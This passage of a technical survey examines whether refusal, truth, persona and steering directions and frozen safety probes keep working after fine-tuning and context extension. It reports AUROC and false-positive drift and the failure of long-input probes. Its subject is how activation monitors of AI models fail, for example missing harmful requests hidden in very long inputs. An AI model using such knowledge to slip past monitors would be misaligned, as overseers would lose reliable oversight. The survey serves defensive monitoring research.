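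The low cosine for Llama may partly reflect where Du and colleagues took the directions. They used the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in the Instruct model. The base model's template was very short, so the fourth token from the end is probably part of the instruction itself. Gemma is a cleaner case because its two directions come from the same layer and token position, and the base direction still transferred badly.

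Vector length could matter too. Du and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, so a short base direction would affect the model less than a long native one, even if both pointed the same way. Scaling both to the same length would have separated the two explanations.

The score of 0.85 on the Tulu model doesn't fit the overall pattern, and Du and colleagues call it abnormal. They suggest that this model may already be more inclined to refuse. A small change is enough to make such a model refuse, so even a poorly aligned vector can produce a high refusal rate.

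### Why a trained behaviour transfers worse

Representing truth helps a base model predict text, because how a text continues often depends on whether a claim in it is correct. The truth direction exists by the end of pretraining and later layers use it, so moving it would do little to lower the fine-tuning loss. Ordinary text contains far fewer chat-style refusals than factual claims. The base Llama model refused 21% of harmful prompts, compared with 98–99% for the two tuned models. Instruction tuning must therefore create most of the link between a harmful request and a refusal.

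As a result, the difference in means can measure different things in the two models. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by a unit vector *a* for their content and a perpendicular unit vector *b* for the decision to refuse. The difference in means might be *a* + 0.1*b* in the base model and 0.3*a* + *b* in the chat model. The cosine between them is 0.38, an angle of 68 degrees. Adding the base vector to the chat model's hidden state would move it only a tenth as far along *b* as adding the chat model's own vector. Neither *a* nor *b* has rotated in this example, but the difference in means combines them in different proportions.

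Context extension usually trains on ordinary text and isn't meant to create any of the four concepts. The predictions for refusal therefore depend on the order of extension and instruction tuning:

- **Extending a chat model.** The model already knows how to refuse, so its refusal direction should transfer about as well as a truth direction.
- **Extending a base model and then tuning it.** A refusal direction from the base model should transfer poorly to the new chat model. A direction from the older chat model has a better chance, as the Tulu result suggests, because both chat models learned to refuse from similar starting weights. The Qwen2.5 pair described earlier is of this kind.

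Truth directions should transfer in both cases.

### Drift in a model that already refuses

The prediction for an extended chat model could still fail, because a refusal direction can drift during training unrelated to refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (a separate study from the one by Du, Li and colleagues), Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on a mix of logic problems and general dialogue. They recomputed the refusal direction as training went on and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

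In all three models, the refusal direction moved steadily away from its starting point over 10 passes through the data, with much of the movement in the first pass. The drift tended to increase with depth in the Llama models. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers but still strong in the deep ones. A refusal direction from an early layer might therefore be safer to reuse than one from a late layer, provided that it works well at that layer.

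To test whether this drift weakens refusal, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Let r be the original refusal direction, x₀ a hidden state before training and x the same hidden state during training. The penalty grows with

|r·x − r·x₀|

and the total loss is the usual loss plus α times the penalty, summed over layers and answer tokens. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction drifted less and the model stayed safer, typically without losing any of the benefit of the training. Values of 1 or 2 made the model safer still but reduced its gains on the training tasks. This supports a causal link, although a penalty of this kind may also help by restraining the training in general.

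A developer could in principle use the same penalty during context extension. The penalty would constrain one component of each hidden state, whereas LongReD trains the model to match whole hidden states at several layers. There seems to be no published test of this.

Instruction tuning teaches a model how to begin its answers, which directly affects refusal, so the drift is probably larger than it would be after the same amount of training on ordinary text. But because the early drift is rapid, even an extension as short as Gradient's isn't necessarily safe.

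A model may stop refusing even if its refusal direction survives fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that after fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal signal was still present inside the model but no longer dominated its output. A frozen probe could therefore detect a refusal signal in a model that goes on to comply, so a team also needs to check the model's answers.

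### Harmfulness as a separate concept

A chat model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

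Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change the model's judgement of the prompt, while the refusal direction mainly makes it respond negatively.

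This separation may help explain why the direction from the base Llama model transferred poorly. If that direction came from the end of the instruction, as its token position suggests, it may have captured harmfulness more than refusal. Shifting the measurement by a few tokens can change which concept a team measures, even if the model has not changed.

The internal representation of harmfulness also seems robust to further training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, and the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction hardly changed. They report a similar result for the refusal representation. The harmfulness score is an average over all layers, so it could hide a shift at one of them. The fine-tuning also used at most 400 examples, which is far less data than context extension uses.

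For a context-extended chat model, these results suggest tracking the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its own token position. If only the harmfulness direction still works, the model probably still recognizes harmful requests but responds to them differently.

### Sentiment

There is less evidence on sentiment. The search found no clear measurement of a sentiment direction in the same model before and after fine-tuning. Sadeghi and Becker include sentiment, but they compare different models and rely on a fitted map.

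In their paper, the best direction for probing was never the best one for steering, for either truth or sentiment. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means. For sentiment, a direction between the two steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. A team that uses one kind of direction before context extension and another kind afterward could mistake the difference between the directions for a change in the model.

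*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) tests whether a map between internal coordinate systems can carry a sentiment steering vector from one separately fine-tuned copy of a base model to another. The experimenters relabelled the copies' coordinates before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how far a sentiment direction drifts without relabelling.

The experimenters also avoided comparing vectors that have little effect. For vectors in the feed-forward (MLP) part of the network, they report transfer results only at layer 14, where the native vector's effect was easiest to detect.

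The sentiment direction should survive context extension about as well as the truth direction, because it too is present before any instruction tuning. RoPE rescaling should also have less effect at the early adjective position that Tigges and colleagues used than at the end of a long text. This prediction follows from the general argument, and no fine-tuning result supports it.

### Personas

In the OLMo 3 experiment, Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied how persona directions change for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. They adapted the usual method for finding persona directions to a base model, using 100 generated answers per trait. They steered the model at layer 16 or 20 and had another language model score its answers to 20 separate prompts.

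Each trait developed at its own pace. The steering effect for evil levelled off after about 12 billion training tokens, while the effect for humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. If directions that form late are more likely to change in later training, as the evidence on refusal suggests, context extension would be more likely to change a humour vector than an evil vector.

Persona vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints still steered later models effectively, even though their cosine with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. Some of that angle may be estimation noise, since early models produce fewer usable answers. The directions moved mostly early in training and then less and less, and the cosine between neighbouring checkpoints stayed high throughout.

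Later training also changed how strongly the traits appeared. Supervised fine-tuning reduced impoliteness, but evil and sycophancy fell only with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore argue that post-training mostly adjusts a persona's strength and keeps its direction. If an extended model is tuned again, an old persona vector might need a new value of α even if the persona's direction hasn't changed.

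The main findings also held qualitatively in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer, but this doesn't show that persona vectors survive context extension in general.

Developers can also use persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning, which depends more heavily on a stable direction. They project the model's hidden states onto an old persona vector and watch for changes. If context extension rotates the direction or shifts all hidden states along it, the projections could change even though the model's personality has not. Steering results can't rule this out, because such a shift has little effect on steering.

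### Steering vectors for mathematics

In a paper first posted in 2023, Panickssery and others found similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2, as Du and colleagues recount. This suggests that steering vectors can survive instruction tuning.

In more recent work on mathematics, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, rewarding correct answers while keeping the model's weights fixed. They then moved the vectors between models of the same family. In the table, 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as vectors trained on the recipient itself, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means they made the model worse.

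| Transfer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Mathematics vectors from a base model kept more than half of their benefit in the Instruct model, while transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. Du and colleagues found the reverse for refusal directions, which transferred well from chat models to base models but poorly the other way. The mathematics vectors may transfer better from base to Instruct because they bring out abilities that the base model already has and that instruction tuning largely preserves. The base-to-Instruct results are more relevant here because a team reusing an old steering vector also moves it from an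 earlier model to a later one.

Transfer between the general models and the Math versions was mostly weaker. Sinii and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 4K window, and its RoPE settings may differ from those of the general model. If they do, that difference could explain the weaker transfer, but specialised mathematical training could explain it equally well.

Successful transfer also doesn't always mean that the two models share a concept direction. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to each prompt, without any steering, produced about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A vector like this could work in any related model that benefits from the same opening word. Comparing it with random vectors wouldn't reveal this shortcut, so teams should also check which words a transferred vector promotes.

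Vectors from different layers were not interchangeable either. When Sinii and colleagues steered at one layer, the resulting change in activations quickly became almost perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers. A team transferring a vector should therefore try it at its original layer first, and at other layers only if that fails.

### Expectations for context extension

These expectations are judgements from indirect evidence. They assume a light extension like Gradient's and prompts that fit in the original context window. A heavier extension would make all of them less certain.

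| Concept | Evidence | Kind of update | Expectation for context extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Probes and steering transfer with little loss (Du, Li and colleagues) | Instruction tuning | Old probe and steering vector probably still work |
| Refusal, chat model extended | Direction drifts, often more in deep layers (Du, Fan and colleagues) | Instruction tuning on harmless data | Probably usable, but less certain than truth |
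| Refusal, base model extended and then tuned | On Instruct, the base direction scores 0.08 and the Tulu direction 0.98 (Du, Li and colleagues) | Instruction tuning | Base direction probably fails; the older chat model's may work |
| Harmfulness | Reading hardly changes (Zhao and colleagues) | Fine-tuning that weakens refusal | Probably stable at the last instruction token |
| Sentiment | Mapped probes keep most of their performance (Sadeghi and Becker) | None; comparison of different models | Probably stable, with little evidence |
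| Persona | Early vectors still steer the final model (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Pretraining, context extension and post-training combined | Steering probably works, perhaps with a different α |
| Mathematics | Base vectors keep 55–94% of their benefit in Instruct models (Sinii and colleagues) | Instruction tuning | Partial to nearly full transfer |

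## Testing old probes on the updated model

An old probe is useful on an updated model only if it still ranks positive examples above negative ones and its threshold still separates the two. Published tests show that an update can preserve the ranking but make the old threshold inaccurate.

### The frozen-probe test

For a probe that flags harmful requests, the test has five steps:

1. Fit the probe on the original model. Set its threshold on separate benign prompts, for example so that it flags 1% of them.
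2. Save everything the score depends on: the weights, the constant, the layer, the token positions, the threshold and any standardisation of the hidden states.
3. Run a third set of labelled prompts through both models as identical token sequences.
4. Score these prompts with the frozen probe, and record the AUROC, false-positive rate and true-positive rate for each model.
5. Fit a new probe on the updated model, using the original training prompts and layer, and score the same test prompts with it.

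Many probes standardise their inputs by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before they apply the weights. In a frozen probe, these means and standard deviations must come from the original model. Recomputing them on the updated model adapts the probe to that model, which can hide part of the performance loss caused by fine-tuning.

A probe refitted on the updated model shows how well a linear probe could do there. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to models fine-tuned from those. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.908. On a version that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model, the old probe reached 0.897, only 0.011 lower, while a refitted probe reached 0.930, which is 0.033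 higher than the old one. On Meta's chat version, the old probe improved to 0.925, and a refitted one reached 0.948.

Measuring a low false-positive rate accurately requires many benign prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold for a 1% rate is about the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could by chance be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Using the same threshold and test prompts for both models removes much of this noise from the comparison. Shire and Kim also redraw the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times and average the results.

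### When every score shifts

Suppose that the scores of benign prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and the same spread. A threshold for 1% false positives then sits at 2.33. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the share of benign prompts above the threshold becomes

1 − Φ(2.33 − 1) = 9.2%

As with the offset in the earlier truth-probe example, the AUROC does not change.

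| Change in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up by one standard deviation | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

On a service with a million benign requests a day, the upward shift would increase false alarms from 10,000 to 92,000. The downward shift is harder to notice, because operators would see fewer alarms while the probe missed most harmful requests.

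A change in the spread of the benign scores can also change the false-positive rate. If their standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 6%. The AUROC falls to 0.952, a loss that many teams would accept.

### How often the ranking fails

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran the largest of these tests, covering two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 12 kinds of update. It measured only how well the probes rank prompts, not whether their thresholds still work. Five of the updates are forms of quantisation. The other seven use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. None of the updates changes the rotary settings.

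The probes monitor four properties of a prompt:

- **Harmfulness** is whether the request is harmful.
- **High-stakes** is whether the situation is a serious one, judged on synthetic prompts written from templates.
- **Privacy** is whether the text contains personal information.
- **Refusal-compliance** is whether a request is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe. The labels describe the prompt and not the model's answer, so this probe is not a test of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

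Duan tested each probe at six fixed layers and trained it five times on different subsamples. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample, which Duan calls cells. Duan counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop.

| Update | Median AUROC change | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, by type | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
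| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit quantised model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The monitors also differed widely. These figures combine all of the updates, including quantisation:

| Monitor | Median AUROC change | Median change in true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
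| High-stakes | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

The true-positive rates use a threshold chosen for each model to give 1% false positives, so they don't show what happens at a frozen threshold. They are also coarse, because each test set has at most about 150 benign prompts and a 1% rate therefore allows only one false alarm.

The number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. All 720 LoRA cells come from six fine-tunes, three for each model, and the 720 merged cells repeat them as a numerical check. Different training data might have given quite different percentages. For example, one of each model's three fine-tunes taught it to remove personal information from text, which probably disturbed the representation that the privacy probe reads.

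Duan also refitted probes in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This matches the rotation case in the earlier truth-probe example, but extra variation along the old probe's axis could produce the same result.

### How often the threshold fails

Shire and Kim set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold and measured what the probe flagged after 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets. For each original model, they chose the layer where the probe best separated held-out prompts.

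AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 results, and none counts as a failure by Duan's criteria. However, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% on Mistral-7B v0.1 to 15.12% on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The true-positive rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, as expected when most scores move upwards.

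The rate doubled in eight of the nine results for updates that started from a base model and used plain text as input. It doubled in only two of nine other updates, most of which went from one chat model to another and were read through a chat template. Shire and Kim used different data and token positions for the two groups, so they do not attribute the difference to the kind of update. They also cite an anonymous 2026 submission that followed OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B through post-training. It reports that updates to an already tuned model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to a base model, which is encouraging for a team extending a chat model's context.

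Tsatsos saw a similar drift at the default threshold, a predicted 50% probability that a prompt is unsafe. The probes flagged 29–42% of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38–68% on the DeepSeek versions. Yet on a test set that combined these prompts with toxic ones, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042.

Shire and Kim explain most of the drift with the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be these values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. Their model converts each old score f into

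f′ = μ₁ + (f − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many converted scores exceed the old threshold. In 63 combinations of update and layer, this gave the observed change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. Many of those rates had barely moved. In the 22 combinations where the rate had moved by more than that factor, the formula succeeded in 77%, while a version with only the shift in the mean succeeded in 41%. The spread therefore matters as well as the offset. The formula uses scores from the updated model, so it explains a change but cannot forecast one.

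A team can check for this failure without new labels. In 156 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim counted how many stored benign prompts exceeded the old threshold before and after the update. This check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged only 2% of those cases. Benign prompts can't be used to measure how many harmful requests the probe still catches, so a team should also keep some labelled harmful prompts.

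The training data affect the size of the drift. Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B v0.1 on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and separately on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of about 1.6 with Alpaca and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF (geometric means across layers). Longer training did not increase the drift. Context extension trains mostly on ordinary text, which is closer to Alpaca than to safety data, so it may cause less drift than safety tuning. However, Shire and Kim trained only once on each dataset.

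### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Some of the results only seem to conflict, since a probe can keep its AUROC while its threshold fails. But the AUROC results differ too. Duan reports big drops in 43% of LoRA cells, while Shire and Kim report none in their 18 main results.

The choice of layer seems to explain little of this. Duan used layers 4 to 24 whether or not they suited the concept, while Shire and Kim used the best layer. But when Shire and Kim looked at all 156 combinations of update and layer in the group that mostly started from base models, only two met Duan's criteria for a big drop or an unusable probe.

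LoRA itself doesn't explain the larger drop in Duan's fine-tunes either. The median AUROC change was about −0.009 in Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes, against −0.037 in Duan's. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got results closer to Duan's. According to Shire and Kim, they found that standard probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUROC on average across layers in versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned with LoRA on only 256 or 512 refusal examples.

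The monitored concept explains more. Privacy probes account for 360 of Duan's 768 big drops, and Shire and Kim tested only probes for harmful requests. Das and Fioretto (*NeuroFilter*, 2026) also found privacy probes fragile. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B to detect attempts to extract private information from an insurance assistant, then applied them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy fell at most layers, though several later layers held up. They advise retraining probes after fine-tuning. For the same update, the AUROC of Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe rose slightly, from 0.909 to 0.913, but its false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.6. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the loss that Das and Fioretto report could come from an offset in the probes' scores.

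This does not explain why Duan's harmfulness probes had big drops in 36% of cells, since their prompts came from WildGuardMix, which Shire and Kim also used. The remaining difference may come from how the probes were built. Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and read only the last token. Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts, averaged over many tokens and applied strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small. When there are fewer training prompts than dimensions, many directions can separate the training data perfectly, and a probe may learn one that fine-tuning easily disturbs.

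Two of Shire and Kim's side tests support this explanation. With weaker regularisation, the largest AUROC fall at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. When they read only the last token of the chat template, one update that had raised the AUROC by 0.003 lowered it by 0.048, although they also chose new layers for this test. However, Tsatsos trained on only 450 prompts with the default regularisation, and the probes never lost more than 0.011 on the dataset they came from. Shire and Kim call the difference from Duan unexplained. Differences in layer choice, data and kind of update only partly explain why the papers' results differ, so a team should not assume that either paper's figures apply to its own probe.

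Tsatsos also found that the difference-in-means direction between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, with no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUROC. If rotation were the only problem and the noise were equal in all directions, the probes on the DeepSeek versions would have kept 82–86% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved, but they kept 88–98%. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts in those models, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

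### Updates that changed the rotary settings

Five of the updates in Shire and Kim's paper changed the rotary settings. They are the closest evidence from probes on context extension found so far, but each is a full release whose weights also changed in other ways. The bracketed labels are the paper's, and the multiplier is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Change in settings | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
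|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B (1g) | RoPE scaling added; window 8K to 128K | 3.22 | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 (1h) | Base 10,000 to 1 million; sliding window removed | 1.01 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 (2a) | Base 10,000 to 1 million; sliding window removed | 0.055 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2b) | RoPE scaling added; window 8K to 128K | 2.25 | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
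| Phi-3-mini-128k to Phi-3.5-mini (2d) | New LongRoPE factors; same window | 1.17 | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

Shire and Kim ran the Mistral base-model update outside their main set of 18, and the paper's main results table omits it.

The old probes ranked examples about as well as before in all four updates with a reported AUROC. The largest loss was 0.004, which is within the range of changes for updates that left the rotary settings alone (−0.006 to +0.005). The false-positive multipliers for those other updates ranged from 0.78 to 17.4, and only the Mistral-Instruct update falls outside that range. Its results closely resemble the downward shift in the worked example, since its false-positive rate fell almost to zero and its true-positive rate halved, while its AUROC hardly changed.

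The different instruction tuning of the two chat models is a more likely cause of that shift than the hundredfold increase in the RoPE base. The Mistral base-model update included the same increase, and the false-positive rate didn't change there. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests used different prompts, layers and token positions.

Two other comparisons are closer, because each uses the same original model, dataset, layer and probe settings:

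| Original model | Updated model | Rotary settings | False-positive rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | Unchanged | 17.4 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Base raised | 1.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unchanged | 2.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Rescaled | 3.22 |

For Mistral, instruction tuning made the probe's threshold unusable, but the new rotary base did not. This holds only at the selected layer; at the worst layer, the update to v0.2 multiplied the false-positive rate by 2.89.

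For Llama, the move to version 3.1 had at least as much effect as instruction tuning. The change in rotary angles is an unlikely cause, at least for short prompts. Llama 3.1's configuration file keeps the same rotation for every pair of dimensions that completes a full turn within 2,048 tokens. For two tokens 50 positions apart, the angle changes by less than 3 degrees in any pair. Mistral's larger rotary base changes the angles of many pairs far more at that distance, yet the Mistral base-model probe kept its false-positive rate. The drift in Llama therefore probably comes from the changes in its weights.

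The Llama base-model update also shows that a general similarity score can miss changes in a probe's false-positive rate. Linear CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, and equals 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale. For this pair it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two, up or down, at 14 of the 17 layers. At a 1% target, the evidence for this drift is a little weaker than the size of the change suggests. Shire and Kim tested whether the new model missed the target by clearly more than the old one did, and for this pair they detected a difference only with a threshold set for 5% false positives.

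The new default system message may contribute to the drift in the chat version of the Llama update. The result also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate doubled when they averaged over the user's message, but fell by at least half when they read only the last token of the template. A frozen-probe result at one token position may therefore be a poor guide to the result at another.

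The Phi update replaced the model's LongRoPE factors but kept the 128K window, so it changed rotary settings without extending the context. On the ordinary benign prompts in WildGuardMix, the old probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17%. On XSTest, which contains safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the probe flagged 2.18 times as many prompts as before. A threshold that works on ordinary benign prompts can still fail on difficult ones, so a team should test both.

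There is also some evidence on truth, although it comes from probes refitted at each checkpoint. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measures truth probes' error on successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, whose long-context stage falls between the end of its second training stage and the released base model. With a million labelled examples, the error was 0.105 at the end of the second stage and 0.111 in the released model. Truth was about as easy to read after the extension as before it, which makes the "lost" outcome unlikely for this model. These results don't show whether the direction rotated or a threshold would have drifted. Testing that would require applying a probe fitted on the earlier checkpoint, with its original threshold, to the released model.

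## Testing directions on inputs longer than the old window

A concept direction that passes every test on short prompts can still fail at 100,000 tokens. Developers extend context windows so that users can submit whole code repositories or very long conversations. A team that wants to monitor or steer the model on such inputs therefore has to test its directions on them too. A failure on long inputs is not necessarily caused by the extension training, because long inputs change the hidden states of any model.

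### How length alone can weaken a direction

Attention weights sum to 1, so each extra token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score of 8 and each of N filler tokens a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + N), which is 0.75 with 1,000 filler tokens and 0.03 with 100,000. With the longer input, any part of the class difference that passes through this head shrinks by about 96%, and the concept direction turns towards the parts that other heads carry, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

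YaRN's multiplier on attention scores counteracts this. At s = 16, it raises the score of 8 to about 13, which brings the relevant token's weight at 100,000 tokens to 0.82. Heads in real models also put much of their attention on the first few tokens and weight filler tokens unequally, so the loss could be much smaller than in this example.

Length can shift a probe's scores because part of the hidden state depends on position. If the probe averages its score over the whole input, a short harmful passage has little effect on the average. The text added to lengthen the input can also change how the model represents the passage.

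### Comparing models at several lengths

The ideal experiment would run the original and extended models on both short and long inputs. The original model can't supply the long result, because inputs beyond its window break its predictions. For a model extended from 8K to 128K, the available comparisons are these:

| Model | 1K tokens | 8K tokens | 100K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | No |
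| Rescaled, no further training | Yes | Yes | Only if it still predicts text well |
| Extended | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The extended model's results at 1K and 100K show how much the direction loses with length. They don't show whether the extension training made the model more or less sensitive to length. Inside the old window, a team can measure that directly. Let O and E be the separation between the classes, d′, in the original and extended models. The effect of extension on length sensitivity is

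(E at 8K − E at 1K) − (O at 8K − O at 1K)

Suppose the original model's d′ falls from 3.0 to 2.7 and the extended model's falls from 2.9 to 2.6. Both drops are 0.3, so the extension has not changed how length affects the direction up to 8K. If the extended model's d′ drops to 1.2 at 100K, the cause is still unknown.

The rescaled model has the original weights, so it can help show whether the extension training caused the loss. If its d′ at 100K is also about 1.2, the loss was there before the training. If it is 2.5, the training probably caused the loss. A value near 0 is hard to interpret, because the rescaled model may be unable to process such a long input. Rescaling without training kept perplexity stable in only some of the earlier examples, so the team should check perplexity at each length before using the result. The short-trained model and the repeat run described under "Choosing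 model pairs and controls" remain useful for the short cells.

The team should also estimate a new direction from long inputs in the extended model and compare it with the one from short inputs, using separate halves of the prompts as before. If the two directions agree but the old probe fails, the likely causes are an offset, a loss of gain, extra noise or the way the probe pools its scores.

### Keeping the passage fixed and varying the filler

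Long documents differ from short prompts in much more than length. To isolate length, the team can put different amounts of filler before the same short passages, such as the true and false statements from the original test, and score only the passage tokens. True and false statements should follow the same filler, so that any shift due to position affects both classes equally.

The filler has to come before the passage because each token in these models attends only to earlier tokens. Text after the passage can't change the passage's hidden states unless the model adjusts its rotary settings to the total length. Without that adjustment, later text affects the probe's output only if the probe reads a later token or pools over the whole input.

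Tests on long inputs need to control for what the filler contains, as well as its length. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 400 harmful instructions with random words, an unrelated document and a related document, all of the same length. The four models tested were least safe with the related document, while random words and unrelated documents gave similar results. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used random tokens, fiction, related Wikipedia articles and lists of other tasks, at lengths from 1K to 200K tokens. A team could combine the two designs and test each kind of filler at each length.

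The team can also separate the number of filler tokens from their distance to the passage. It can keep a short opening text and skip the position numbers ahead, so that the passage starts at position 100,000 with few tokens before it. If the direction fails in this test, distance is enough to break it. If it fails only with real filler, the cause is more likely competition for attention or the filler's content.

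The software can save compute on these tests by processing a filler text once, storing the result and reusing it for every passage. But 500 passages after the same filler test only one filler, so the team should use several filler texts of each kind and resample whole filler texts when it computes confidence intervals.

### Short-trained probes on very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind provide the most detailed evidence on probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of their 3,175 training examples were single short prompts. Attack prompts in the short set had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

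The prompts in the long tests combined requests with the contents of code repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Training inputs | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
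| Linear, mean over all tokens | Short | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | Short | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention, weighted mean over all tokens | Short | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| 20 heads, maximum over single tokens | Short | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Attention, maximum over 10-token windows | Short | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
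| AlphaEvolve design | Short | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, weighted mean over all tokens | Long | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The two linear probes are the most informative for a team with an old direction. Both are trained using a mean over tokens. At test time, the second replaces the mean with a moving average that gives equal weight to the current token's score and the previous average, then takes the highest value in the input. This change cuts the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%. The linear direction still responded to the harmful request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens, but averaging over all of them had hidden the response.

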